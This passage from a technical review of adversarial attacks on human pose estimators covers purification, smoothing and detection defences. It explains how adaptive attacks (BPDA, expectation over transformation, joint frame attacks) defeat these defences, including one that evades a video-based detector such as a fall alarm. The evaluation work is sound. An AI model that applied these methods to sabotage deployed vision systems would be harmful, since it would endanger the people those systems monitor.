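An attack that maximises L_joint can still fail once the heatmaps are averaged. Suppose it leaves a true peak of 0.6 and a false peak of 0.7 in each of two sets of heatmaps, but the false peaks are in different places. Each set alone would give the wrong wrist position. In the average, the true peak is still 0.6 while each false peak drops to 0.35, so the software reads out the correct position. Maximising L_avg makes the attacker put both false peaks in the same place. The base attack's margin loss works here unchanged, as long as it is computed on the averaged heatmaps.

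### Attacking through a filter

A blur is a weighted sum, so it has an exact gradient. Write K for the blur and z = Kx for the blurred image. The chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(H(Kx), y) = Kᵀ ∇_z L(H(z), y)

For a symmetric filter, Kᵀ is the same blur as K, apart from small differences at the image border. The attacker computes the gradient at the blurred image and then blurs the gradient. In practice, she places the filter inside the model and uses automatic differentiation on the combined system. The blurred gradient contains few of the fine alternations that the filter would remove, so the attack uses its perturbation budget on broader patches that pass through the filter.

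Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how much attacking through the transformation matters on classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. PGD computed on the bare ResNet-50 fooled the model with an averaging filter in front of it on 31.4% of images, while PGD computed through the filter fooled it on all of them. Against a defence that adds slight noise before blurring, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 100%. There is no obvious reason why blurring would protect a pose estimator any better. A direct test would take an afternoon, but none seems to have been published.

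An adaptive attack has to be computed through the transformation that the defence uses. Perturbations computed through the averaging filter also defeated the noise-and-blur defence on every image, but they succeeded on only 35.8% of images when the defence was JPEG compression and 7.4% when it was DiffPure. If a paper proposes compression and tests it with an attack computed through blur, a low success rate doesn't show whether compression would withstand an attack computed through compression.

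### Steps without a usable gradient

Compression includes rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker gets no useful gradient by backpropagating through it. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation g on the forward pass, then replaces it on the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses the gradient at the transformed image as the gradient at the original.

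BPDA breaks the defence that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. Ordinary PGD would not move the pixels, because rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so BPDA uses the gradient at the rounded image instead. Suppose a pixel has the value 117, which rounds to 112, and this gradient is positive, so a brighter pixel would raise the loss. In steps of 2, the attacker moves the original value to 119, which still rounds to 112, and then to 121, which rounds to 128. She has changed the network's input by 16 using 4 of the 8 levels she is allowed.

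Most deep-learning libraries can do this in one line:

z = x + constant(g(x) − x)

The library treats the part marked as constant as a fixed number when it computes gradients. z equals g(x), but its gradient with respect to x is that of the identity.

The stand-in has to resemble the transformation. The identity function is a reasonable stand-in for JPEG compression, since the compressed photograph still looks like the original. It would be a poor one for mirroring, because it would apply the gradient for the left side of the picture to the right side. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate gradient is imperfect but find it useful enough when its errors average out over many steps. A BPDA attack therefore needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

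BPDA is also a poor substitute for a real gradient when one is available. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, re-tested a defence called DISCO on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and zero under attacks that used the real gradient. A tester should use BPDA only for the step that needs it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which defends software agents that read web pages from images, does this in its adaptive attack, using BPDA for JPEG compression and exact gradients through every other defence.

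### Random steps

When a defence makes random choices, the gradient differs from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation, EOT, replaces the single gradient with an average over many draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(t_k(x)), y)

Each t_k is a new random draw of the transformation t, f is the network, and K is the number of draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method so that adversarial examples would stay effective when the angle and viewpoint change, and it works equally well when the defender causes the changes.

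A small example shows why one draw is not enough. Suppose random resizing uses four equally likely sizes, and the gradient for one pixel is +1 at three of them and −7 at the fourth. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 7)/4 = −1, so the attacker should make the pixel darker. A single draw gives the wrong sign three times out of four. More steps don't help, because PGD uses only the sign, so the pixel goes up in three steps out of four and ends near +ε, the wrong end of its range. If the attacker averages 20 draws before taking the sign, she moves the pixel in the right direction about 91% of the time.

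The following loop replaces the inner loop of the base attack when the defence transforms its input.

```
for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
    G ← 0
    repeat K times:
        r   ← fresh random settings (size, noise, flip)
        z   ← the real transformation of x + δ under r
        y_r ← the true joints, moved in the same way
        L   ← attack loss of the heatmaps for z against y_r
        G   ← G + (gradient of L with respect to δ) / K,
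              with a stand-in only for steps that have no gradient
    δ ← δ + α · sign(G)
    clip δ to [−ε, ε], then x + δ to [0, 255]

score the finished image with new random settings
```

An attack on a pose estimator has to move the joint positions along with the image, a step with no counterpart in classification. If the software shrinks the crop, the correct wrist position moves towards the corner or the centre, and an attack that uses the old position would push the peak away from the wrong place. If the defence averages the heatmaps from several random copies, the attack should average them before computing the loss, as in L_avg.

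The number of attack steps needs the same convergence check as before. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* extended its attack to 180 steps and added another 100-step run for two diffusion purifiers. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for the other. But the check covered only 20 pages, and the interval for the larger drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points.

Averaging gradients over random draws can stall an attack. If brightening a pixel helps the attack on some draws and darkening it helps on others, the gradients cancel, even though the attack could have beaten the defence on one group of draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this a gradient dilemma and concentrate their attack on the vulnerable draws.

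They also object that many evaluations run the random defence only once per attacked image, although an attacker who fails can submit the same image again. An attack that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. For a random defence, a report should give the average score over several runs and the score from the worst of a stated number of runs.

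### How DiffPure's robustness figures fell

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo gradually added noise. For purification, the software first adds noise in t\* small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (random Gaussian noise)

where βₜ sets the amount of noise at step t. The trained model then removes the noise, also in steps. With enough noise, the clean image and the attacked one become hard to tell apart, so their restored versions should be similar. Lee and Kim varied t\* from 30 to 300, which gave a total noise variance of 0.012 to 0.606. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a typical size of 14 to 99 levels, well above an attack budget of 8.

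Longer diffusion adds more noise, which removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that classifiers lost accuracy on clean images as diffusion got longer. Short diffusion was easier to attack because the attacker could compute gradients through it. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate length. A pose estimator would probably need shorter diffusion than a classifier to keep its keypoints precise, which would leave it less protected.

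Computing the attacker's gradient is the hard part of the evaluation. Purification may run a large network dozens of times per image, and ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every run in memory. To avoid storing these results, some early evaluations used BPDA with the identity function, while DiffPure's own evaluation used the adjoint method. The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving an equation backwards, so it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

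Lee and Kim instead attacked through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger diffusion steps, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly. They took 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8, and tested the resulting images on the full purifier. Later work avoided this approximation with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results when the backward pass needs them. *ADBM* (2024) used it to attack DiffPure with full gradients, many draws and many steps.

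*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites DiffPure's original figure of 70.64%, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares it with later estimates for the same defence on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with averaged draws, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
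| Original DiffPure paper | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with averaged draws, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with averaged draws, full gradients | 45.83% |

The defence is the same throughout, and only the attack improves. The last two rows come from different methods and nearly agree, so a figure in the mid-forties is a fairly credible upper limit on the defence's accuracy under this kind of attack. Another purifier, GDMP, fell further, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under surrogate gradients. SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, reduced accuracy to 49.28% when measured with the correct gradients, compared with 53.69% for the classifier it was supposed to protect.

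Newer evaluations have not settled on one protocol. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim, with 20 draws and 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with averaged draws is more effective, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its figures can be compared with those for adversarial training. In the table, a similar choice raises DiffPure's measured robustness by about 17 points.

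Other attacks do even more damage. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that a gradient attack on a purified classifier steers the diffusion model itself, so that the "purified" image is adversarial. It attributes the earlier robustness figures to inaccurate gradients and to testing each image with a single random purification. Its low-frequency attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 in tests by *TARO* (2026). That attack limits a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the change to each pixel, so the result is not comparable with those in the table above. The purifier that *TARO* proposes kept 90.10% under the same attack. Only *TARO* has reported that figure so far, and DiffPure's results also looked good when only its proposers had reported them.

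Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked DiffPure on larger photographs without using its gradients, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels. They computed the perturbation through a different purifier with three denoising steps. After DiffPure, the classifier failed on 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for PGD on the bare classifier. The same attack with BPDA in place of real gradients reached 15.8%. They explain that diffusion changes even a clean image considerably, so BPDA's identity function approximates it poorly.

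Much of the protection that remains seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considered an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that these defences work more by evading the attack than by removing the perturbation. An engineer who fixes the random seed to get repeatable poses could therefore lose most of the benefit without noticing.

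### Purification for pose estimators

There seems to be no published test of diffusion purification on a human pose estimator. The closest work is *VideoPure* (2025), which purifies videos for action recognition networks. Three of its four adaptive attacks use BPDA, which worked poorly against diffusion purification on still images, so the fourth, a gradient attack built for diffusion purifiers, deserves the most weight. If purification moves a hand by three pixels, a video classifier can still give the right label, but a pose estimator will put the hand in the wrong place.

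The amount of computation required may be one reason for the gap. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weak diffusion defence that used only nine steps, few enough to compute the gradient through all of them. After 100 attack steps, the defence's worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The test took two days on two A100 graphics cards, at 16 images per card per day. An earlier attempt to save time by training a simpler network to imitate the purifier failed, probably because the network could not reproduce the variation between random draws.

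The three-step attack by Wang, Zheng and colleagues is far faster, at 2.3 minutes per image. One run over the 3,000 MPII validation images would take about 115 hours, and a few hundred images would be enough for a first answer. It would be worth first running the purifier on clean photographs and measuring average precision at strict OKS thresholds, because its robustness doesn't matter if purification alone moves the predicted wrists and ankles too far for the intended use.

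### Median smoothing

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee against every attack within a Euclidean budget. It adds strong Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and combines the answers, using a vote if the network is a classifier. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes the median instead, which extends the method to networks that output coordinates.

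The proof rests on a property of Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ρ the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If some event happens with probability p on noisy copies of the clean image, then on noisy copies of the attacked image its probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The perturbation shifts the centre of the noise cloud by ρ, and two clouds whose centres are close together compared with σ overlap too much for any event's probability to change a great deal.

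Chiang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of ρ = 0.36 and noise of σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so ρ/σ = 1.44. Suppose the predicted column of a wrist is at most 99 in 92.5% of noisy copies. Since Φ(1.44) is about 0.925, the probability that the prediction is at most 99 under attack is at least Φ(1.44 − 1.44), or 50%, so the median stays at or below 99. By the same reasoning, if the 7.5th percentile is column 93, the median stays at or above 93. No perturbation within the budget can therefore move the median prediction outside columns 93 to 99.

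The mean would give a much weaker guarantee than the median, because its bound depends on the whole range of possible outputs. For a crop 192 pixels wide and a mean prediction at column 96, the corresponding bounds are columns 14 and 178, even if every noisy copy gives exactly 96. A few outlying predictions would also shift the mean but have little effect on the median.

The software has to estimate the percentiles from samples. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per image and chose slightly wider limits, roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the sorted values, so that each limit holds with 99.999% confidence. The limits on a keypoint's row and column form a rectangle. The keypoint is certifiably correct under PCKh if every corner of the rectangle lies within half a head size of the true position.

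The experiments tested object detection, not pose estimation. The detector YOLOv3 scored an average precision of 48.66% on COCO at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The best smoothed version scored 32.04% on clean images, with a certified average precision of 4.18%, which is the guaranteed minimum under any attack within the budget. Without a denoising network to clean up the noisy copies first, the clean score fell to 9.49% and the certified score to 0.44%.

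Some of the loss arises because a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order change with the noise. Chiang and colleagues had to sort the boxes and group them by position and label before they could take medians. A top-down pose estimator avoids this problem because it always returns the same joints in the same order. Bottom-up systems would still face it, since the number of people they return varies.

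The certified budget is tiny. Its Euclidean length of 0.36 is about 92 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or about a quarter of a level per value when spread evenly over the 147,456 values of a 256 by 192 crop. A per-pixel budget of 2 levels, which most viewers cannot see, allows a Euclidean length of 768 levels, more than eight times as much. Keeping the same percentiles at that budget would require noise with a standard deviation of about 530 levels, twice the range from black to white, which is too much for any estimator to locate a wrist.

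A smoothed model may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. An attack with 20 PGD steps and five random draws per step lowered the detector's recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is loose. They are probably right, but a short attack with so few draws is weak evidence of robustness. Smoothing would also require 60,000 network runs for each second of video, at 2,000 runs per image and 30 frames per second.

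### Certified keypoint detection

Formal verification provides a guarantee in a different way, by leaving the network unchanged and calculating limits on its output for a whole set of altered images. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) does this for systems that find keypoints on an object and use them to calculate its position and orientation. The method turns a limit on the pose error into a standard verification problem for classifiers, which existing tools can solve. It covers semantic perturbations, meaning realistic changes to the scene, but not yet movements of the object from one place to another. Such a certificate protects against PGD noise only if the certified set includes images with that noise.

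The method also gives each keypoint its own error allowance, which makes it stricter than necessary. Suppose an application works as long as the errors of two keypoints add up to no more than 10 pixels. Splitting the allowance equally gives 5 pixels to each, so the verifier rejects errors of 7 and 1, although the application would still work. The newer method in *From Decoupled to Coupled* verifies all the keypoints jointly.

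The word "certifiable" has other meanings in this literature. *From Decoupled to Coupled* reviews methods that correct keypoints found in a three-dimensional point cloud and guarantee that the resulting object pose is right. Those guarantees don't show how far a faint change to a photograph could move the predicted position of a person's wrist. People are also harder to certify than rigid objects. A rigid object's known shape ties its keypoints together, so a limit on its pose can be converted into limits on all of them, whereas a person's wrist can move while every other joint stays still.

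## Detecting attacked images and video frames

An attack detector, which is separate from the person detector in a top-down system, only has to determine whether a predicted pose can be trusted. That seems easier than placing every joint correctly under attack, but it achieves less because a flagged frame leaves the software without a pose. An attacker can therefore disable a fall alarm by getting every frame flagged.

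### Heatmap shape

An attack might distort the shape of the bumps in a heatmap. Shah and colleagues looked for this in the eight-stack hourglass by comparing each heatmap with an ideal bump centred on the network's predicted position, whether or not the prediction was correct, so that the comparison measured only shape. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Its average over the validation images was 0.000640 for clean images, 0.000902 under untargeted attacks and 0.001024 under targeted attacks, which often left two bumps. They judged that the test could not detect attacks reliably.

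They may be right, but three averages are not enough to tell, because a detector has to judge each image separately. The published averages show that untargeted attacks raised the mean score by 41%, but not how much scores vary between images. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked images are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.0001, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images also flags 62% of attacked ones. If it is 0.0005, a threshold with the same false-positive rate flags only 4% of attacked images.

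The divergence is also insensitive because they treated heatmap values as logarithms of probabilities. A cell with a score of 1 therefore counts as only 2.7 times as probable as an empty cell, and even a complete second bump barely changes the distribution. Comparing the heights of the two tallest separate bumps would probably be a better test for targeted attacks, but it would also flag some clean images, such as those where the network gives similar scores to the left and right knee.

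Neither version is likely to work against an attacker who knows about it. A targeted squared-error attack already pushes the heatmap towards a single ideal bump at the false joint and zeros everywhere else, which is the kind of heatmap that passes a shape test. The attacker may only need to run the attack for longer.

### Impossible bodies

Software could also check whether a human body could take the predicted pose, for example by flagging a forearm three times as long as the upper arm. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a check detects attacks. It should catch some of the poses that DeepPose produced under a ten-step untargeted attack, which Shah and colleagues describe as ranging from highly unlikely to impossible.

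This check should do much worse against targeted attacks. The target poses came from annotated photographs of real people, so a fully successful attack produces a pose that some person took. An attacker can also move just one wrist by a head's length, which is enough to fail PCKh and often leaves a believable arm. The check can't be very strict either, because an arm pointing at the camera looks extremely short in a clean photograph.

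A photo-sharing service could look for universal perturbations by checking whether the estimator outputs similar skeletons for unrelated photographs. The same check would raise false alarms on video of one person standing still, where poses repeat without any attack.

### AdvIT: comparing a frame with earlier ones

In video, a defender can also compare neighbouring frames, because a person's pose changes little between them. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this consistency to detect attacks in several vision tasks, including human pose estimation. It relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved from one frame to another.

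```
input: current frame X[t], earlier frames X[t−1] ... X[t−k],
       pose model g, flow estimator R

pose ← g(X[t])
for i = 1, ..., k:
    flow   ← R(X[t−i], X[t])
    flow   ← flow + random noise
    pseudo ← X[t−i], with its pixels moved along the flow
    d[i]   ← disagreement between g(pseudo) and pose
flag X[t] if the disagreement is too high
```

Suppose a wrist moves three pixels to the right between two clean frames. The flow estimate captures the movement, the warp shifts the earlier wrist by about three pixels, and the two predicted poses nearly agree. If an attacker perturbs only the current frame, so that the model places the wrist 40 pixels away, the two poses disagree. The model still finds the wrist in roughly the right place in the pseudo-frame, because every pixel value there comes from the clean earlier frame. If the attacker has perturbed the earlier frame too, the warp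 and the random noise shift its perturbation slightly, which may stop it from working.

The pseudo-frame is only a rough copy. In the pose experiments, its root-mean-square error was 0.098 with one earlier frame and 0.127 with five. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these errors equal 25 to 32 levels out of 255, far more than the perturbations. Xiao and colleagues found that the error had little effect on detection. In the segmentation experiments, they added more noise to the flow without making detection worse.

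The supplement reports detection as AUC, the area under the curve of attacks caught against false alarms. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The attacks used the Houdini loss with up to 1,000 iterations. "Shuffle" and "transpose" are two kinds of false target pose.

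| Pose experiment | Earlier frames | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transpose | Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transpose | Attacked | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Perturbation limit 2 | Not given | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Perturbation limit 16 | Not given | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Perturbation limit 32 | Not given | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

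These figures are high and stay high as the attack gets stronger, whereas in object detection the AUC with one earlier frame fell to 83.5% at a limit of 32. The first four rows of the table, which used a limit of 8, mostly show perfect separation, but limits of 2 and 16 both give slightly lower values, so some other setting must have changed between the two sets of experiments. The limit of 8 is also hard to interpret. The supplement describes it as a Euclidean length, but that would be only about 0.02 levels per value on a 256 by 192 crop, so it probably means an average change per pixel.

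Xiao and colleagues report a running time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and call this real-time. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest configuration could check every frame, while the slowest could check about one in twelve.

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) proposes a similar detector for video classification and adds denoisers that try to repair the flagged frames. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) criticises AdvIT for not including such a repair step. It also notes that a similar detector with spatial and temporal repair steps, apparently the 2019 one, had been tested only against black-box attacks.

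### AdvIT's adaptive attack

AdvIT did face an adaptive attack, and Xiao and colleagues state that the detection rate stayed almost the same. Their attacker looks for a perturbation E of the current frame that produces the false pose Y in both the frame and its pseudo-frames:

minimise ℓ(g(Xₜ + E), Y) + (1/N) Σ_z Σᵢ ℓ(g(warp(Xₜ₋ᵢ, R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ + E) + α_z)), Y)

Here ℓ is the attack loss, α_z is one draw of the random noise, and i runs over the earlier frames. Each step averages over N = 30 draws, following expectation over transformation. (As printed in the supplement by Xiao and colleagues, the second term lacks the pose model g. This must be a slip, since the loss would otherwise compare an image with a pose.)

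The earlier frames Xₜ₋ᵢ are unperturbed in this formula. E affects the pseudo-frame only through the flow estimate R, so it can change where the earlier frame's pixels go but not their values. To produce the false pose there, the attacker has to distort the flow so that a warped but otherwise clean picture misleads the pose model despite the random noise, which is much harder than adding a pattern to the pixels.

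An attacker may be able to evade AdvIT by manipulating its optical flow estimates. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) passed gradients through a differentiable flow algorithm to the video frames and greatly reduced the accuracy of action classifiers, often by changing a single frame. Attacks on flow networks can also alter the estimated motion of one chosen object while leaving the rest of the scene nearly unaffected. AdvIT's flow network, FlowNet 2.0, is differentiable, so the attacker has exact gradients. But the action classifiers took the flow itself as input, while AdvIT uses it only to move pixels, which gives the attacker less control.

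The stated result is therefore believable for an attacker who can change only one frame. It doesn't cover an attacker who has tampered with the camera or the video file and can change every frame. The experiments with attacked earlier frames are closer to that case, but they used what the supplement calls an "independent frame attack", in which each frame's perturbation was computed separately and without regard to the warp. The supplement also gives no detection figures for the adaptive attack, and no other group seems to have published a new attack on AdvIT.

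### Attacking every frame of a clip

An attacker who controls the video can optimise the perturbations of all frames together:

minimise Σₛ [ ℓ(g(Xₛ + Eₛ), Yₛ) + (1/N) Σ_z Σᵢ ℓ(g(warp(Xₛ₋ᵢ + Eₛ₋ᵢ, Fₛ,ᵢ + α_z)), Yₛ) ]

where Fₛ,ᵢ is the flow estimated between the two perturbed frames. The pseudo-frame now contains the pixels of Eₛ₋ᵢ, so the attacker no longer needs to corrupt the flow. The perturbation only has to keep working after a small displacement.

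To evade AdvIT, the false poses Yₛ should move with the body. Suppose the attacker wants the wrist to appear 40 pixels to the right of its true position throughout the clip. If the true wrist moves three pixels between frames, so does the false one. An accurate flow estimate moves the earlier perturbation by the same three pixels, so the false wrist appears at the same position in the pseudo-frame and the current frame. The two poses agree, and AdvIT does not flag the frame. A false pose that jumps from frame to frame would be much easier to detect.

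Related work suggests that perturbations can survive this kind of warp. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) protects people in videos by disrupting face detection. It computes a perturbation for one frame and moves it to neighbouring frames along the optical flow, on the hypothesis that perturbations follow the image content. It also notes that imperfect flow introduces artefacts. The method targets face detection and, unlike AdvIT, adds no deliberate noise to the flow, so it doesn't prove that AdvIT would fail.

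The joint attack requires a lot of computation but is feasible. With five earlier frames and 30 noise draws, each step takes 151 gradient computations through the pose model per frame. A hundred steps on a three-second clip would take about 1.4 million, slightly fewer than the base attack takes on the MPII validation set. Running the flow network would add to this.

The tester should first try adding one universal perturbation to every frame, which takes much less computation than the joint attack because it needs no gradients through the flow. The perturbation may well produce the same false skeleton in the frame and the pseudo-frame. If AdvIT misses many of these frames, the joint attack is hardly necessary. Catching them would be only weak evidence that AdvIT can detect the joint attack, which is tuned to the warp.

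Xiao and colleagues also found it hard to fool one flow estimator with perturbations made for another, so keeping the choice of estimator secret could hinder an attacker who depends on corrupting the flow. Secrecy should help less against the joint attack, because any accurate estimator will carry the perturbation along with the body.

### Fooling the model and the detector together

Whatever the attack detector measures, its attacker has two aims, a wrong pose and a passed test. For a single image she can write them as

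maximise L(H(x + δ), y) − λ · max(D(x + δ) − τ + m, 0)

with every pixel change still limited to ε. L is the attack loss on the heatmaps H, D is the suspicion score, τ is the threshold above which the detector flags an image, m is a small safety margin, and λ sets the weight of the second aim. The penalty disappears once the image passes with room to spare, so the attack can put the rest of its effort into moving joints.

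Such attacks have worked well against detectors in image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They defeated all ten, although the most resistant methods required nearly visible changes to the digits. One detector, which reads a classifier's internal features, had previously caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% while flagging 28% of clean images. It failed completely against an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, which needed a perturbation about a third larger but still invisible.

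Carlini and Wagner's most useful example for a tester is a detector that the obvious adaptive attack failed to beat. The detector ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and flagged images on which the predictions varied. When Carlini and Wagner added this variation to their loss, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They then switched to a loss that pushed many copies of the network, each with random units switched off, towards the same wrong label, and the attack succeeded on 98% of images. So when a single adaptive attack leaves the detection rate unchanged, as the one on AdvIT did, the reason may only be a badly chosen loss.

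The usual difficulty with PGD is choosing λ, the weight on the suspicion score. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the pose loss at a rate of 0.002 and the suspicion score at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.498, so PGD darkens the pixel, which lowers the suspicion score but also lowers the pose loss. With λ = 0.001, the gradient is +0.0015, and PGD brightens the pixel. A tester should try several values across a wide range. Carlini and Wagner avoided a similar conflict by working in two phases, first finding an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusting it until it also passed the detector. The attack should save an image only if that image both produces a wrong pose and passes the detector.

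Carlini and Wagner also found that one detector worked because the handwritten digits in its data had a black border. Attacks added faint noise to the border, and the detector picked up that noise. It found no such signal in photographs without a black border. The same problem can arise with pose crops when a person stands at the edge of the picture and the software pads the crop with a constant colour. An attack computed on the crop may perturb the padding, which an attack on the original photograph could never do. A detector trained on such crops could score very well and be useless in practice.

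### Why AUC is not enough

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses one. For example, two detectors could both have an AUC of 98% but catch very different shares of attacks when their thresholds are set to flag 1% of clean frames. The first scores 96% of attacked frames above every clean frame and cannot separate the other 4% from clean ones, so it catches 96% of attacks. The second scores 2% of clean frames, perhaps those with a scene cut or very fast movement, above every attacked frame. It separates all the other clean frames from attacked ones, but at this threshold it catches no attacks.

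If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 98% catches 72% of attacks while flagging 1% of clean images, and one with an AUC of 96.3% catches 58%. The supplement to *AdvIT* describes its AUC values as detection rates, which makes detection sound more reliable than these figures suggest. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

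Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for video. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, which would mean 1,080 false alarms an hour. If the camera is under attack for one minute a day and the detector catches 90% of the attacked frames, it will raise about 1,600 true alarms and 25,900 false ones a day, so only 6% of its alarms will be real. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a rate of about 0.0009%, and checking that a detector achieves this takes hundreds of thousands of clean frames.

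Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but less than it would if errors were independent. Independent errors would produce three in a row about once every nine hours. But fast movement can cause false alarms in many consecutive frames. If half of all false alarms are followed by another in the next frame, there will be about 270 runs of three an hour, counting overlapping ones. An attacker can also evade the rule by leaving every third frame unaltered.

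### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for classifiers, building a strong detector is mostly not a way to avoid the difficulty of building a robust model. Given unlimited computing time, a detector that works against perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists perturbations of size ε/2.

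In the proof, a classifier with a detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, giving x̂. The new classifier works as follows.

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any accepted image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ and return the label of x′.

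The search must succeed, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The original system is robust up to that distance and has accepted x′, so the label is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Searching all nearby images is far too slow for a practical classifier, so Tramèr uses the construction to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The claims for one CIFAR-10 detector, for example, implied 75% accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, where the best robust classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several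 of the detectors completely.

The main objection is that a slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one, in which case a strong detector would not be surprising. Tramèr grants that nobody has ruled this out, but he replies that robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power, and the construction uses no extra data. Results from certified defences, whose accuracy figures are proven, are consistent with his view. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4 levels, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8 levels.

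Tramèr's theorem concerns class labels, but his argument applies to poses almost unchanged. It uses the label only to determine whether an answer is correct, and a joint such as the wrist can count as correct if it is within half a head size of its true position. Applied to each joint in turn, the argument converts a pose estimator with a detector at ε = 8 into a slow estimator with at least the same PCKh at ε = 4. The attack budget must be a true distance, such as a per-pixel limit, Euclidean length or the number of changed pixels. The theorem does not cover patches, because they are measured by the size of one connected area.

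The reverse conversion, from a robust estimator to a detector, loses some precision. Tramèr's construction rejects an image if any neighbour within ε/2 gets a different label. Two correct wrist positions can differ by up to twice the permitted error, so a pose version has to accept differences that large. An accepted position can then be wrong by up to three times the original error, or one and a half head sizes for PCKh@0.5.

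Tramèr could compare each detector with the best robust classifier at half the perturbation budget, but there seem to be no published scores for adversarially trained pose estimators under PGD to serve as the baseline for pose. AdvIT's AUC figures wouldn't fit the comparison anyway, because Tramèr found that a single AUC gives no useful bound on the error rate he needs. To get that bound, he had to add together the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate, all at one threshold.

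The reduction does clarify that AdvIT's results depend on the earlier frames being clean. When they are, the software can get a robust estimate of the current pose from the pseudo-frame, so near-perfect detection is unsurprising. When the attacker can change every frame, there is no clean reference, and a detector that caught nearly all attacks at a budget of 8 would imply an estimator that resists nearly all attacks on the whole clip at a budget of 4. Other researchers would probably try to break such a detector.

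## Testing the whole system: person detection, several people and video

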